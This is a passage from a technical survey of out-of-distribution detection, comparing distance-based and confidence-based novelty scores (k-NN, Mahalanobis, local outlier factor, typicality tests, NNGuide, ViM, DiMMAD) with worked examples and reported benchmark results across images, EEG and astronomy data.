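| Vision transformer | 54.5% | 39.3% |

The Mahalanobis distance was better by large margins in some cases, while k-NN was only ever better by small ones. Differences in feature length can't explain this in Müller and Hein's CIFAR-100 tests, because both distances used vectors of length 1. Across eight networks, the mean FPR95 was 44.1% for the Mahalanobis distance and 50.9% for k-NN, which suggests that modelling the elongated shape of the classes is often worth the risk of missing a gap inside one.

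k-NN can also miss new inputs that fall between classes. Park and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a classifier trained on cats and dogs. Suppose the giraffes were at 50, 60 and 70 degrees on the circle of unit vectors. With *k* = 2, the six reference vectors would score the same as before, so the threshold would still be 0.347. A new animal at 35 degrees would be 15 degrees from its two nearest neighbours and score 0.261, so it would pass. The classifier's output might well show that the animal is new, since it is halfway between the two classes. Park and colleagues add that such outputs are often overconfident far from the training data, where distances work well.

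### Dense and sparse classes

A single threshold on the k-NN distance applies the same cutoff everywhere, however closely the training examples are spaced. Suppose the horses are very alike, with neighbouring vectors 0.1 apart, and the giraffes are varied, with neighbouring vectors 1 apart. With *k* = 1, a threshold that accepts most giraffes must be above 1, so it also accepts a zebra 0.8 from the nearest horse, even though that is eight times the usual spacing between horses. A new giraffe 1.2 from the nearest giraffe gets a higher novelty score than the zebra, although its distance is only slightly larger than usual for giraffes.

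The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, corrects for this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Let *r*ₖ(*o*) be the distance from a reference vector *o* to its own *k*-th nearest neighbour. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each of the *k* nearest neighbours *o* of *z*, take the larger of ‖*z* − *o*‖ and *r*ₖ(*o*).
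2. Average these *k* values and take the reciprocal, which gives a local density ℓ(*z*).
3. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by that of *z*:

LOF(*z*) = (1/*k*) Σₒ ℓ(*o*) / ℓ(*z*).

A value near 1 means that *z* is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a large value means that it is much more isolated than they are. In the example with *k* = 1, the zebra has a local density of 1/0.8 and the nearest horse has a local density of 1/0.1, so the zebra's factor is 8. The giraffe's factor is only 1.2, so the zebra now correctly counts as far more novel.

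This advantage did not appear in the one comparison Sun and colleagues report. On the features of a contrastively trained network, with CIFAR-10 as ID, the local outlier factor had an average FPR95 of 40.06%, compared with 11.07% for k-NN. The AUROC figures were much closer, at 93.47% and 97.93%. Four other established outlier detectors also did worse than k-NN, with FPR95 between 37% and 76%.

One possible explanation is that the factor becomes too large in very dense regions. If some training photographs are nearly identical, with vectors 0.001 apart, a new horse image whose vector is only 0.05 away from theirs gets a factor of about 50. A few images like this would raise the threshold needed to accept 95% of ID images, which would harm FPR95 much more than AUROC. There may also have been little to correct, since contrastive training pulls the images within each class together and CIFAR-10's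 classes are equal in size. The result is a good reason not to replace k-NN with the local outlier factor by default. It is weaker evidence for datasets with some dense and some sparse classes, and Sun and colleagues tried only *k* = 50 for the factor.

### Dense regions and typical regions

With many features, the place where the density is highest may contain almost no data. In a Gaussian with 512 uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, the density is highest at the mean. But the squared distance from the mean is a sum of 512 squared deviations that average 1 each, so a random vector is about √512 = 22.6 from the mean, and roughly 95% of vectors are between 21.2 and 24.0 from it. This thin shell is called the typical region. The density at the mean is e²⁵⁶ times higher than in the shell, but the region around the mean has so little volume that practically no vector falls there.

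If horses followed this distribution, an input exactly at the mean would be unlike any real horse but would still have a Mahalanobis distance of 0. The k-NN distance has the same problem. Two random horses are about √1,024 = 32 apart, but the mean is only about 22.6 from each of them, so an input at the mean appears to have closer neighbours than a real horse does.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed this effect as the explanation for a surprising failure. Glow, a network that estimates the density of images, assigns higher density to SVHN's house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on. Yet when researchers generate new images from the model, none look like house numbers. Their remedy is to flag inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually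 low. For a batch of *M* inputs, the test computes

| −(1/*M*) Σₘ log *p*(*x*ₘ) − *H* |,

where *H* is the average of −log *p*(*x*) over the training data, and flags the batch if the result exceeds a threshold set on held-out data. For one vector from the Gaussian above, this is ½|*D*² − 512|, where *D* is the Mahalanobis distance. An input at the mean scores 256 and one at a distance of 30 scores 194, while about 95% of horses score below 31. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, the test detected several of the OOD datasets that had caused problems, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically with the model that estimated the density.

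The test is weaker for single inputs than for batches. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry explain in *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning* that the log density can vary a lot among ID inputs, so one unusual value may be due to chance. They group each input with its nearest neighbours, 10 vectors in all, and check whether the group's squared deviations along each direction of the fitted Gaussian are typical of the training data. With CIFAR-100 as ID, this improved on the AUROC of k-NN, from 82.8% to 89.8% on SVHN and from 58.3% to 77.0% on MNIST, but only from 73.9% to 75.5% on CIFAR-10. With features from a network trained in the standard way, the AUROC on SVHN fell to 47.3%.

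These gains may not carry over to normal use, because Keshtmand and colleagues take the neighbours from the other test images. An SVHN image in their test can be grouped with thousands of similar images. A single photograph of an elephant among a thousand photographs of horses would be grouped mostly with horses, which would make it look more typical.

The difference between dense and typical regions also depends on how many directions the features vary in. With 10 directions instead of 512, about 95% of distances from the mean lie between 1.8 and 4.5, so an input near the mean is much less unusual. Since feature vectors tend to vary along relatively few directions, the problem may be milder for them than for raw images.

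### Density depends on the coordinates

Both ways of using density, as a simple threshold or in a typicality test, run into a more basic difficulty. Suppose a single feature *x* lies between 0 and 1 and the horses have density 2*x*, so horses near 0.9 are common and those near 0.1 are rare. Another engineer might record *x*² or *x*⁴ instead. Either choice keeps all the information, since one can recover *x* from it. But it stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, and the density changes accordingly. If *f* is the new coordinate, then

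density in the new coordinate = density in the old one / |*f* ′(*x*)|.

For *x*⁴, the derivative is 4*x*³, so the density is 2*x*/4*x*³ = 1/(2*x*²).

| Coordinate | Density at *x* = 0.1 | Density at *x* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| *x*² | 1 | 1 |
| *x*⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

Under a density threshold, the horse at 0.1 counts as more novel than the other horse in the first row and more familiar in the last. In the middle row, neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish the two, because every horse has exactly the average log density.

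Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this can happen with any number of features. For practically any ranking of the inputs, an invertible change of coordinates that only stretches or compresses one coordinate can make the density follow that ranking. Even if the overall distribution must stay the same, for example a standard Gaussian, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one when there are two or more features. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) works through a case where searching for low-density anomalies fails after a change of variables.

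In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, about 1 pixel in 1,000 is white and nearly all the others are shades of black, so the white ones stand out to a viewer. But the black shades fill a region of colour space 1,000 times larger than white does, so black and white pixels both have a density of about 0.001. The only pixels with a lower density are a few of a particular dark grey, which hardly anyone would notice.

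Le Lan and Dinh's proof assumes that the ID density is above zero everywhere. They acknowledge an opposing view in another paper from the same period, which assumes that ID and OOD data never overlap and blames the failures on poor density estimates. If an elephant lies where the ID density is exactly zero, the density stays zero in any coordinates, and a perfect model would always detect it. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise in the images makes every density positive. This is true, but a density that is positive only because of noise would usually be extremely small, and only an extreme change of coordinates would hide it. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that the features of a real network are badly distorted.

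The distance formulas differ in which changes of coordinates affect them. Multiplying one feature by 10 can change which neighbours are nearest, and so the k-NN ranking. If the detector recomputes the mean and covariance, the Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear change, but not under a nonlinear one such as *x*⁴. The box count stays the same under a nonlinear change if the change acts on each feature separately, preserves the order of its values and leaves the clusters as they were.

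A larger reference set therefore can't show whether a density threshold suits the task. It improves the density estimate in the chosen coordinates, but those coordinates depend on the encoder, the layer and the scaling, so anyone testing a detector has to test them together. Sun and colleagues' theorem also depends on the coordinates, because it assumes that OOD data are evenly spread where ID data are rare. Data spread evenly over *x* are not evenly spread over *x*⁴, so the assumption can hold in at most one of the two.

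Le Lan and Dinh suggest dividing the ID density by a background density to cancel the stretching factor. If the background is uniform in *x*, the ratios at 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.2 and 1.8 in all three rows of the table. Apart from constants, the relative Mahalanobis distance is the logarithm of such a ratio, with all the training classes pooled as the background. Choosing a background still means guessing where novel inputs will appear.

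## How detector rankings change with the kind of shift

If each distance discards different information, the best detector for one kind of novelty may be a poor choice for another, even on the same network. The individual test-set results behind Sun and colleagues' averages support this. The table shows FPR95 for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one in the standard way and one contrastively.

| OOD data | k-NN, standard | Mahalanobis, standard | k-NN, contrastive | Mahalanobis, contrastive |
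|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 27.97% | 9.24% | 2.42% | 1.51% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 24.68% | 6.02% | 20.06% | 33.60% |
| Textures | 26.74% | 23.21% | 8.09% | 12.98% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 18.50% | 67.73% | 1.78% | 6.09% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 47.84% | 83.50% | 23.02% | 28.41% |

On the standard network, the Mahalanobis distance did better than k-NN on three of the five test sets. k-NN has the better average only because the Mahalanobis distance did so badly on LSUN and Places365. Both of those sets show scenes, but so does a third on which the Mahalanobis distance did very well, so the subject of the photographs doesn't predict which method does better. Differences in cropping or shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels may matter as much.

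The pattern also depends on how the network is trained. With contrastive training, the Mahalanobis distance lost its lead on iSUN and Textures and kept only a one-point lead on SVHN.

With ImageNet as ID, k-NN had an FPR95 of 10.90% on Textures, compared with 53.72% for the energy score. The energy score did better on the other three sets, by 4 points on iNaturalist, 10 on SUN and 13 on Places. k-NN had the better average over all four sets, but without Textures the energy score would average 60.0% and k-NN 68.9%. The energy score would have been the better choice for flagging unfamiliar animals and plants, despite k-NN's better overall average.

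### Why confidence and distance can disagree

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) built two small artificial datasets in *No True State-of-the-Art?* that show how such reversals can happen. Each dataset has two classes and two features. They compared the maximum softmax probability of a linear classifier with the distance to the nearest training example.

In the first dataset, the OOD points are far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier becomes more confident further from its boundary, so it was more confident about the OOD points than about the ID points. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0% and the distance had 100%. In the second dataset, the OOD points are close to the boundary and to a few unusual ID points. Here the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 100% and the distance had 32.5%. A larger *k* might have prevented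 the distance from failing here, just as it protects against stray points in the reference set.

Tajwar and colleagues then trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and tested them on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, without using OOD data for tuning. They repeated the test with only 10% of the training images. The table shows how often the Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC.

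| Compared with | All training images | 10% of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Mean squared distance to the closest class | 12 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

No detector beat another on all 16 pairs. But with all the training images, the Mahalanobis distance won far more often than it lost, so it may still be the better default. If two detectors were equally good and the pairs were independent, one of them would win at least 14 of 16 only about 0.4% of the time. The pairs are not fully independent, because they share three ID datasets, and Zhang and colleagues note that the experiment covered only small datasets and three established detectors.

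The smaller training set changed the results more. Tajwar and colleagues say the Mahalanobis distance did worse because a covariance matrix is hard to estimate from few images. The third detector in the table doesn't need a covariance matrix, and it beat the Mahalanobis distance on 10 of the 16 pairs when data were scarce.

Individual results from Maciejewski and colleagues show that the covariance matrix can hurt detection more than it helps, even with all the training images. The figures are AUROCs for the distance to the nearest class mean.

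| ID and OOD data | Euclidean | Diagonal covariance | Shared covariance | Separate covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% |

Euclidean distance was the best of the four in three rows and the worst in the other. The shared covariance matrix, the usual choice, was the worst on both near-OOD pairs. The diagonal version did best on SVHN with the CIFAR-100 network, but with the CIFAR-10 network its FPR95 was 54% on random noise images, which the other three versions detected almost perfectly. Maciejewski and colleagues used a ResNet-101 for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 for CIFAR-100, so the reversal on SVHN could come from either the training data or the architecture.

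### Near, mid and far shifts

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied more systematically which detectors work best as the shift gets closer or farther. They sorted OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups using four measures of closeness, all computed from CLIP's features. Two compare the whole ID and OOD distributions, one uses the angle between each OOD image and the nearest class centre, and one uses the similarity between each image and the best-matching class name. With CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet were near; SVHN, iSUN and two versions of LSUN were mid; and Places365 and Textures were far.

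They trained a VGG-13 convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer, each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They compared about 20 detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance but not plain k-NN.

One of their two main measures, AUGRC, is based on the share of all inputs that a system accepts and gets wrong. It averages this share as the system goes from accepting nothing to accepting everything. Every accepted OOD input counts as an error, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier left out the ID images that the classifier had got wrong. If a share π of the remaining inputs is OOD, then

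AUGRC = π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + π²/2.

A lower AUGRC is better. Within a test set, π is fixed, so AUGRC and AUROC rank the detectors in the same order, which makes the results easier to compare with those of other studies.

Results from different test sets were combined by ranking the detectors separately for each combination of training data, OOD data, training method and measure. The Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, a second test compares the detectors in pairs, with a correction for the large number of comparisons. The result is a group of detectors statistically tied for first place, which avoids choosing a single winner based on tiny differences.

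| What the detector has to find | Leading detectors, VGG-13 | Leading detectors, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified ID images | Scores based on class probabilities | Scores based on class probabilities |
| Near-OOD images | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Mid- and far-OOD images | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

NNGuide, from Park and colleagues, combines the energy score with similarity to nearby training examples. fDBD measures how far a feature vector is from the boundaries between classes, and CTM measures its cosine similarity to the classifier's weights for each class. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient in the final layer. Kernel PCA measures the distance from a curved version of the subspace that Sjögren and Trygg fit to the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do not name the Mahalanobis distance among the leading detectors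 for either network.

As the shift grew, the best-performing scores on the VGG-13 changed from those based on logits to those based on geometry, while the leaders on the vision transformer hardly changed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute this difference to the VGG-13's tighter classes, which suit scores based on class centres and boundaries, and to the vision transformer keeping more structure from its earlier training. They conclude that the features a network learns matter more than the detector's sophistication.

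The explanation is plausible, but the two networks differ in both architecture and pre-training, so the experiment can't show which difference changed the ranking. The three levels of closeness also use few datasets. The "far" group contains only Places365 and Textures for three of the four training sets, and only SVHN for Tiny ImageNet. The mid group for CIFAR-10 includes the resized LSUN images that Zhang and colleagues excluded because of their artifacts, so a detector may lead on mid-OOD images partly because it detects those artifacts.

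The OpenOOD benchmark shows how much the definition of "near" can matter. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, list the best two detectors in each part of its 2022 version:

| ID data | Best on near-OOD (AUROC) | Lead over second | Best on far-OOD (AUROC) | Lead over second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mahalanobis (98.0%) | 1.5 points | Gram (99.8%) | 0.9 points |
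| CIFAR-10 | k-NN (90.5%) | 2.5 points | k-NN (92.8%) | 0.1 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum logit (81.0%) | 0.9 points | ViM (82.4%) | 0.2 points |
| ImageNet | k-NN (80.8%) | 0.9 points | ViM (98.4%) | 0.4 points |

In the 2022 version of the OpenOOD benchmark, k-NN ranked second on far-OOD images for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so it looked like the best all-round choice. In the 2023 version, its near-OOD AUROC was almost the same for CIFAR-10 but nearly 10 points lower for ImageNet, where the maximum softmax probability overtook it. Zhang and colleagues had changed how they chose the near-OOD sets for ImageNet, which is probably the main reason for the drop.

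### Brain recordings and text

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested detectors on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained a network to separate normal from abnormal recordings, using a dataset of more than 2,300 people. They then altered held-out recordings to mimic accidents that could happen in a hospital, such as plugging electrodes into the wrong channels. Each altered recording can be compared with its original, so differences between patients can't explain the results.

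The table gives the AUROC of three detectors. Two use the classifier, and the third, Signal in the Noise, uses a separate generative model that learns to turn random noise into EEG signals. The detector runs this model backwards on a new recording and checks whether the result looks like ordinary noise.

| Alteration | Mahalanobis | Energy | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different reference electrode | 85.1% | 43.5% | 99.8% |
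| All channels shuffled | 77.5% | 39.1% | 94.2% |
| Sampling rate doubled | 65.4% | 45.1% | 98.9% |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened | 54.1% | 53.6% | 99.0% |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz weakened | 28.5% | 68.4% | 87.2% |

The Mahalanobis distance did better than the energy score on the first three alterations and far worse on the last. The ranking reversed in the same way on a second dataset of 1,122 people, where the Mahalanobis distance reached 92.5% for the reference electrode and 15.3% for the weakened low frequencies, compared with 23.0% and 79.2% for the energy score. Signal in the Noise detected all of these changes with a high AUROC, so the recordings contain enough information to detect them, and the failures come from the classifier's features or from the formulas applied to them.

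An AUROC of 28.5% is worse than guessing. In about 71% of comparisons, the detector scored the altered recording as more familiar than an unaltered one. This is probably because removing slow waves weakens the signal and moves its feature vector closer to the class means. Reversing the score would raise this AUROC to 71.5% but lower the AUROC for the reference electrode to 14.9%. A typicality test, which also flags unusually small distances, could help only if the altered recordings are closer to the means than nearly all unaltered ones.

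Bomatter and Gouk also measured whether rejecting inputs made the classifier more accurate. It was right on 80.5% of unaltered recordings, but on only 67.5% of an equal mix of unaltered recordings and copies with a doubled sampling rate. Rejecting the inputs that Signal in the Noise flagged raised accuracy on the mix to 80.7%, while rejecting those with a low softmax probability raised it only to 69.3%. On the unaltered recordings alone, rejecting by softmax probability raised accuracy to 83.8%, compared with 80.8% for Signal in the Noise. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier likewise found that probability-based scores were best at detecting misclassified ID images.

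The ranking may also differ between photographs and medical images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues that covers 14 medical datasets and 24 detectors. Feature-based detectors did better than probability-based ones in most of its tests, and methods that work on natural images often failed on medical ones.

Szyc and colleagues trained text classifiers on features from BERT, a language model, and changed only the random seed. They report that this could put the detectors in almost any order. The result is evidence that rankings on text are unstable, but it gives no reason to prefer one distance over another.

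### Seeds, networks and flawed test sets

The random seed, which determines a network's initial weights among other things, has little effect on accuracy but can greatly change how well distance-based detectors work. When Szyc and colleagues trained ten ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, the standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points. But k-NN's AUROC on SVHN varied by 50 points between the best and worst network, with a standard deviation of 14.9, and the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC on CIFAR-100 varied by 21.5 points. Scores based on the logits were less sensitive. Szyc and colleagues suggest that class boundaries stay much the same from one seed to the next while the features change, which would affect distances more than logits.

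Small differences in architecture can affect one detector much more than another. Across three public versions of ResNet for small images, the maximum logit's AUROC on SVHN ranged from 70.1% to 89.0%, while k-NN's ranged only from 88.9% to 93.6%. Choosing different OOD images from the same dataset made almost no difference, with standard deviations of about 0.2 points.

Differences between random training seeds could easily account for the order at the top of the 2022 OpenOOD tables, where the leads are between 0.1 and 2.5 points. If the gap between two detectors had a standard deviation of 5 points across trained networks, it would take 100 networks to reduce the standard error of the average gap to 0.5 points.

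Sun and colleagues used the same standard network for all five CIFAR-10 test sets, so the change in detector order between SVHN and LSUN must come from the images, not the seed. However, the best detector on each set might differ for a network trained with another seed.

Some rankings are also more stable across seeds than others. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the three logit-based scores had a lower FPR95 than all four feature-based detectors on all ten seeds. The same was true of ten MobileNets with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. With SVHN as the OOD data, the two groups overlapped on both kinds of network. The near-OOD ranking therefore held across seeds but not across architectures. On one of the public ResNets, k-NN had an AUROC of 88.6% on CIFAR-100, ahead of the energy score at 86.8%.

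Flaws in the test sets are another possible cause. *In or Out?* reports that more than half of the images in some OOD sets for ImageNet contain an object from an ImageNet class. If half the images in Places contained such an object, and every detector accepted 95% of those images as in-distribution, the energy score's FPR95 of 64.92% would correspond to about 35% on the genuine OOD images, and k-NN's 78.15% to about 61%. The gap between the detectors would double, but their order would stay the same. The order could change if the detectors accepted images with ImageNet objects at different rates, for example if only one of them accepted images of a large room with a small dog in it.

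Other flaws favour particular detectors directly. Zhang and colleagues point out that ImageNet-O, another OOD set, consists of images selected because the maximum softmax probability had failed to detect them on a ResNet-50. A distance-based detector that outperforms the maximum softmax probability there may do so because of this selection.

Nobody yet knows exactly how much of the variation in rankings comes from each cause. Szyc and colleagues mostly changed one factor at a time and used only a few OOD sets, while Sun and colleagues compared more OOD sets but on few networks. Separating the causes would require one experiment with many seeds, several architectures and a wide range of clean test sets.

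## Combining several distances and similarity measures

Different distances fail on different inputs, so an obvious remedy is to combine several. If elephants and horses have different feature vectors but one formula does not capture the difference, a second formula applied to the same vectors may do so. However, no combination of formulas can separate an elephant from a horse when the encoder maps both to the same vector. Separating them then requires other features, such as those from an earlier layer or a different network.

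### Many metrics on the same features

Chaini, Bianco and Mahabal (2025), in *In Search of the Unknown Unknowns*, combine 16 distance metrics to find new kinds of astronomical object. Their method, DiMMAD, is meant for surveys such as the Vera C. Rubin Observatory's, which is designed to record brightness changes in millions of objects every night. The features are numbers fitted to each object's light curve (its brightness over time), such as how quickly it brightens and fades, rather than the outputs of a neural network.

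The metrics are Euclidean, city-block, Chebyshev, cosine, correlation, Canberra, Clark, Bray-Curtis, Hellinger, Jaccard, Kulczynski, Lorentzian, Meehl, Motyka, Soergel and Wave-Hedges. DiMMAD measures the distance from a new object to the mean of every known class with each metric. For each metric it keeps the smallest of these distances, and the novelty score is the median of the 16 results:

*s*(*x*) = medianₘ [ min꜀ *d*ₘ(*x*, μ꜀) ].

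A variant takes the median over the classes instead of the minimum.

For example, suppose there are three metrics and one known class with mean (10, 1). The Canberra distance divides the difference in each feature by the sum of the two values, so it measures relative change.

| Object | Euclidean | Canberra | Cosine | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (13, 1) | 3 | 0.13 | 0.0003 | 0.13 |
| (10, 3) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.50 |

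The Euclidean distance ranks (13, 1) as more novel. The other two metrics rank (10, 3) higher, where the smaller feature has tripled, and so does the median. But the median is the Canberra distance in both rows, because that value happens to lie between the other two.

DiMMAD may have the same problem. Chaini and colleagues don't mention rescaling the metrics to a common range, and in their two-dimensional illustration the values reach about 75 for Meehl, 6 for Euclidean and 0.3 for cosine. Without rescaling, a few metrics whose values fall in the middle may largely determine the score.

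Taking the median protects DiMMAD's users from choosing an unsuitable metric, but it also limits what the method can detect. If only one or two of the 16 metrics flag an object, the median barely changes and DiMMAD misses the object.

Chaini and colleagues tested the method on simulated Rubin data with 25 features. The known classes were four types of variable star, and the novel objects came from 34 classes of temporary event, such as supernovae. Astronomers can follow up only a few candidates, so the main measure was purity, the share of novel objects among those ranked highest. Both variants kept purity above 60% for the first few hundred objects. Random selection would have given about 47%, the share of novel objects in the test set. Both variants also found new classes faster than five other methods, including the local outlier factor and an isolation forest, which scores points by how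 easily random splits separate them from the rest.

On real data from the Zwicky Transient Facility, with 11 known classes and four supernova classes as novelties, the variant with the minimum did best. The variant with the median over classes was only about as good as the isolation forest, perhaps because an ordinary object at the centre of its own class can still have a large median distance if most other classes are far away.

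The isolation forest did better when the novelties were rare supernova subtypes and the known classes were 16 other subtypes. When each test contained a single novel class, making up less than 2% of the objects, DiMMAD was among the best methods for most classes, but other methods did better on a few.

None of these tests compares DiMMAD with any one of its 16 metrics used alone, so its advantage could come from combining metrics or from using the means of labelled classes, which the isolation forest and the local outlier factor don't use.

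### Adding the classifier's confidence

The k-NN distance can fail between classes and the classifier's confidence far from them, so NNGuide, the method of Park and colleagues, multiplies confidence by similarity to the training data:

*S*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) · (1/*k*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ cos(*z*ᵢ, *z*).

Here *c*(*x*) is the classifier's confidence in the new input, measured as the negative of the energy score, and *z* is the input's feature vector. *c*ᵢ and *z*ᵢ are the same quantities for a stored training example. The sum runs over the *k* examples with the largest products *c*ᵢ cos(*z*ᵢ, *z*), so an example counts for more if the classifier is confident about it. A higher score means the input is more familiar.

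Suppose every stored example has a confidence of 10:

| Input | Confidence | Mean similarity to neighbours | NNGuide score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary horse | 10 | 0.99 | 99 |
| Animal between horses and giraffes | 4 | 0.97 | 39 |
| Animal far from both | 12 | 0.30 | 36 |

Multiplying confidence by similarity separates both new animals from the horse. Confidence alone would rank the distant animal as the most familiar of the three, and similarity alone would barely distinguish the animal between the classes from the horse.

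Wang and colleagues' ViM (2022), short for virtual-logit matching, instead gives the classifier the option "neither" that the softmax lacks. It starts with a residual *r* like that of Sjögren and Trygg, the length of the part of the feature vector outside the main subspace of the training data. ViM multiplies *r* by a constant α and treats the result as the logit of an extra class. The novelty score is the softmax probability of that class:

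*s*(*x*) = exp(α*r*) / [exp(α*r*) + Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)],

where ℓⱼ are the real logits. The constant α makes the extra logit as large, on average over the training data, as the highest real logit. In the example at the start, an elephant with logits of 6 for "horse" and 1 for "giraffe" was a horse with probability 0.993. If the extra logit is 8, "neither" gets a probability of 0.88 and "horse" only 0.12. The formula ranks inputs in the same order as α*r* plus the energy score, so ViM is a weighted sum whose weight comes from the training data.

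Park and colleagues compared both methods with their ingredients on ImageNet. The table shows the mean FPR95 over five OOD datasets.

| Network | Energy | k-NN | NNGuide | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.0% | 42.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| RegNet | 24.7% | 31.3% | 16.5% | 21.4% |
| MobileNet | 88.7% | 74.2% | 65.9% | 76.3% |
| Vision transformer | 38.4% | 54.5% | 34.2% | 35.2% |

NNGuide beat both the energy score and k-NN on every network. These scores all use the same penultimate-layer features, so the improvement must come from better use of the information already in them.

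The gains were much smaller on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, where NNGuide lowered the energy score's FPR95 only from 66.3% to 64.6%. Park and colleagues attribute this small gain to the weakness of the network, and they found that NNGuide performs better when the confidence score it uses performs better. Adding a second kind of evidence can also make a detector worse. ViM includes the energy score, but its FPR95 on the same network was 80.1%, far worse than that of the energy score alone.

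They also tested simpler combinations and parts of NNGuide on the ResNet-50:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 42.7% | 90.2% |
| Energy | 40.0% | 90.8% |
| Maximum of the two | 42.7% | 90.2% |
| Minimum of the two | 40.0% | 90.8% |
| Sum | 34.0% | 92.3% |
| Product | 33.5% | 92.2% |
| Energy with a Mahalanobis term | 37.2% | 92.0% |
| NNGuide without the weights *c*ᵢ | 36.2% | 91.8% |
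| NNGuide's neighbour term alone | 30.3% | 91.6% |
| NNGuide | 27.8% | 92.9% |

The maximum and minimum each match one of the original scores almost exactly, probably because the two scores have such different ranges that one is nearly always larger. The same problem of scale may affect DiMMAD's median. The sum and the product achieve about half of NNGuide's reduction in FPR95.

Most of the rest seems to come from weighting the training examples by confidence. Park and colleagues suggest that this helps because it favours typical training examples over outliers. The neighbour term alone, which leaves out the new input's own confidence, has a lower FPR95 than the plain product. Its AUROC is also lower, so it is better at the usual threshold but not overall.

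A detector should also tolerate small changes in familiar data. When Park and colleagues replaced the ID test images with ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of the same 1,000 classes, NNGuide still had the lowest FPR95 on ResNet-50 (30.8%) and RegNet (22.0%). ViM did better than NNGuide on the vision transformer, and the Mahalanobis distance did better on MobileNet, each by less than 3 points.

### Adding the feature norm

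Noh and colleagues combine the feature norm, which scaling to length 1 discards, with Mahalanobis distances:

*S*(*x*) = ‖*f*(*x*)‖ / Π_b *D*_b²(*x*).

Here *f*(*x*) is the unscaled penultimate-layer vector, and *D*_b² is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean in block *b* of the network. For the last block, the method scales the vectors to length 1 before measuring the distance. A long vector and small distances give a high score, which means a familiar input. If an elephant's vector is half as long as a horse's, and its squared distance is twice as large in one block and the same in the others, its score is a quarter of the horse's.

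The formula has no parameters to tune, but it still involves a choice of weights. Its logarithm is log ‖*f*‖ minus the sum of the log *D*_b² terms, so the norm and every block have equal weight.

With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Noh and colleagues' detector had a mean FPR95 of 1.5% over six OOD datasets, compared with 14.9% for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the rates were 9.0% and 25.0%. However, the OOD sets include the resized LSUN images, whose artifacts make detection easy. Noh and colleagues also changed the training loss, added the norm and used distances from several blocks, and they don't test these changes separately in their main comparison.

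Another experiment suggests that the earlier blocks aren't always useful. For ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet, Noh and colleagues chose blocks by how well each detected training images rotated by 90 degrees. The last block had an AUROC above 80%, but the others were close to 50%, so they used only the last one. Multiplying by a distance that performs no better than guessing would mostly add noise. However, rotated images are a substitute for real OOD data, and blocks that can't detect them might still detect other kinds of novelty.

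### Different distances on different features

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) combines k-NN and Mahalanobis distances that use different features. The k-NN distance uses penultimate-layer vectors scaled to length 1. The Mahalanobis distance uses the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer (a layer that applies a function such as ReLU to each number), so a network with *r* such layers provides 2*r* features.

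Taking the maximum over image positions can reveal a small object that averaging would hide. The extreme values also keep some information about the size of the activations, which scaling removes from the penultimate layer.

The detector standardises the extreme values and fits one Gaussian to them, ignoring class labels. It adds 1 to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix *M*, which gives *M*′. No direction can then have a weight above 1, so noise in directions with very small variance can't dominate the distance.

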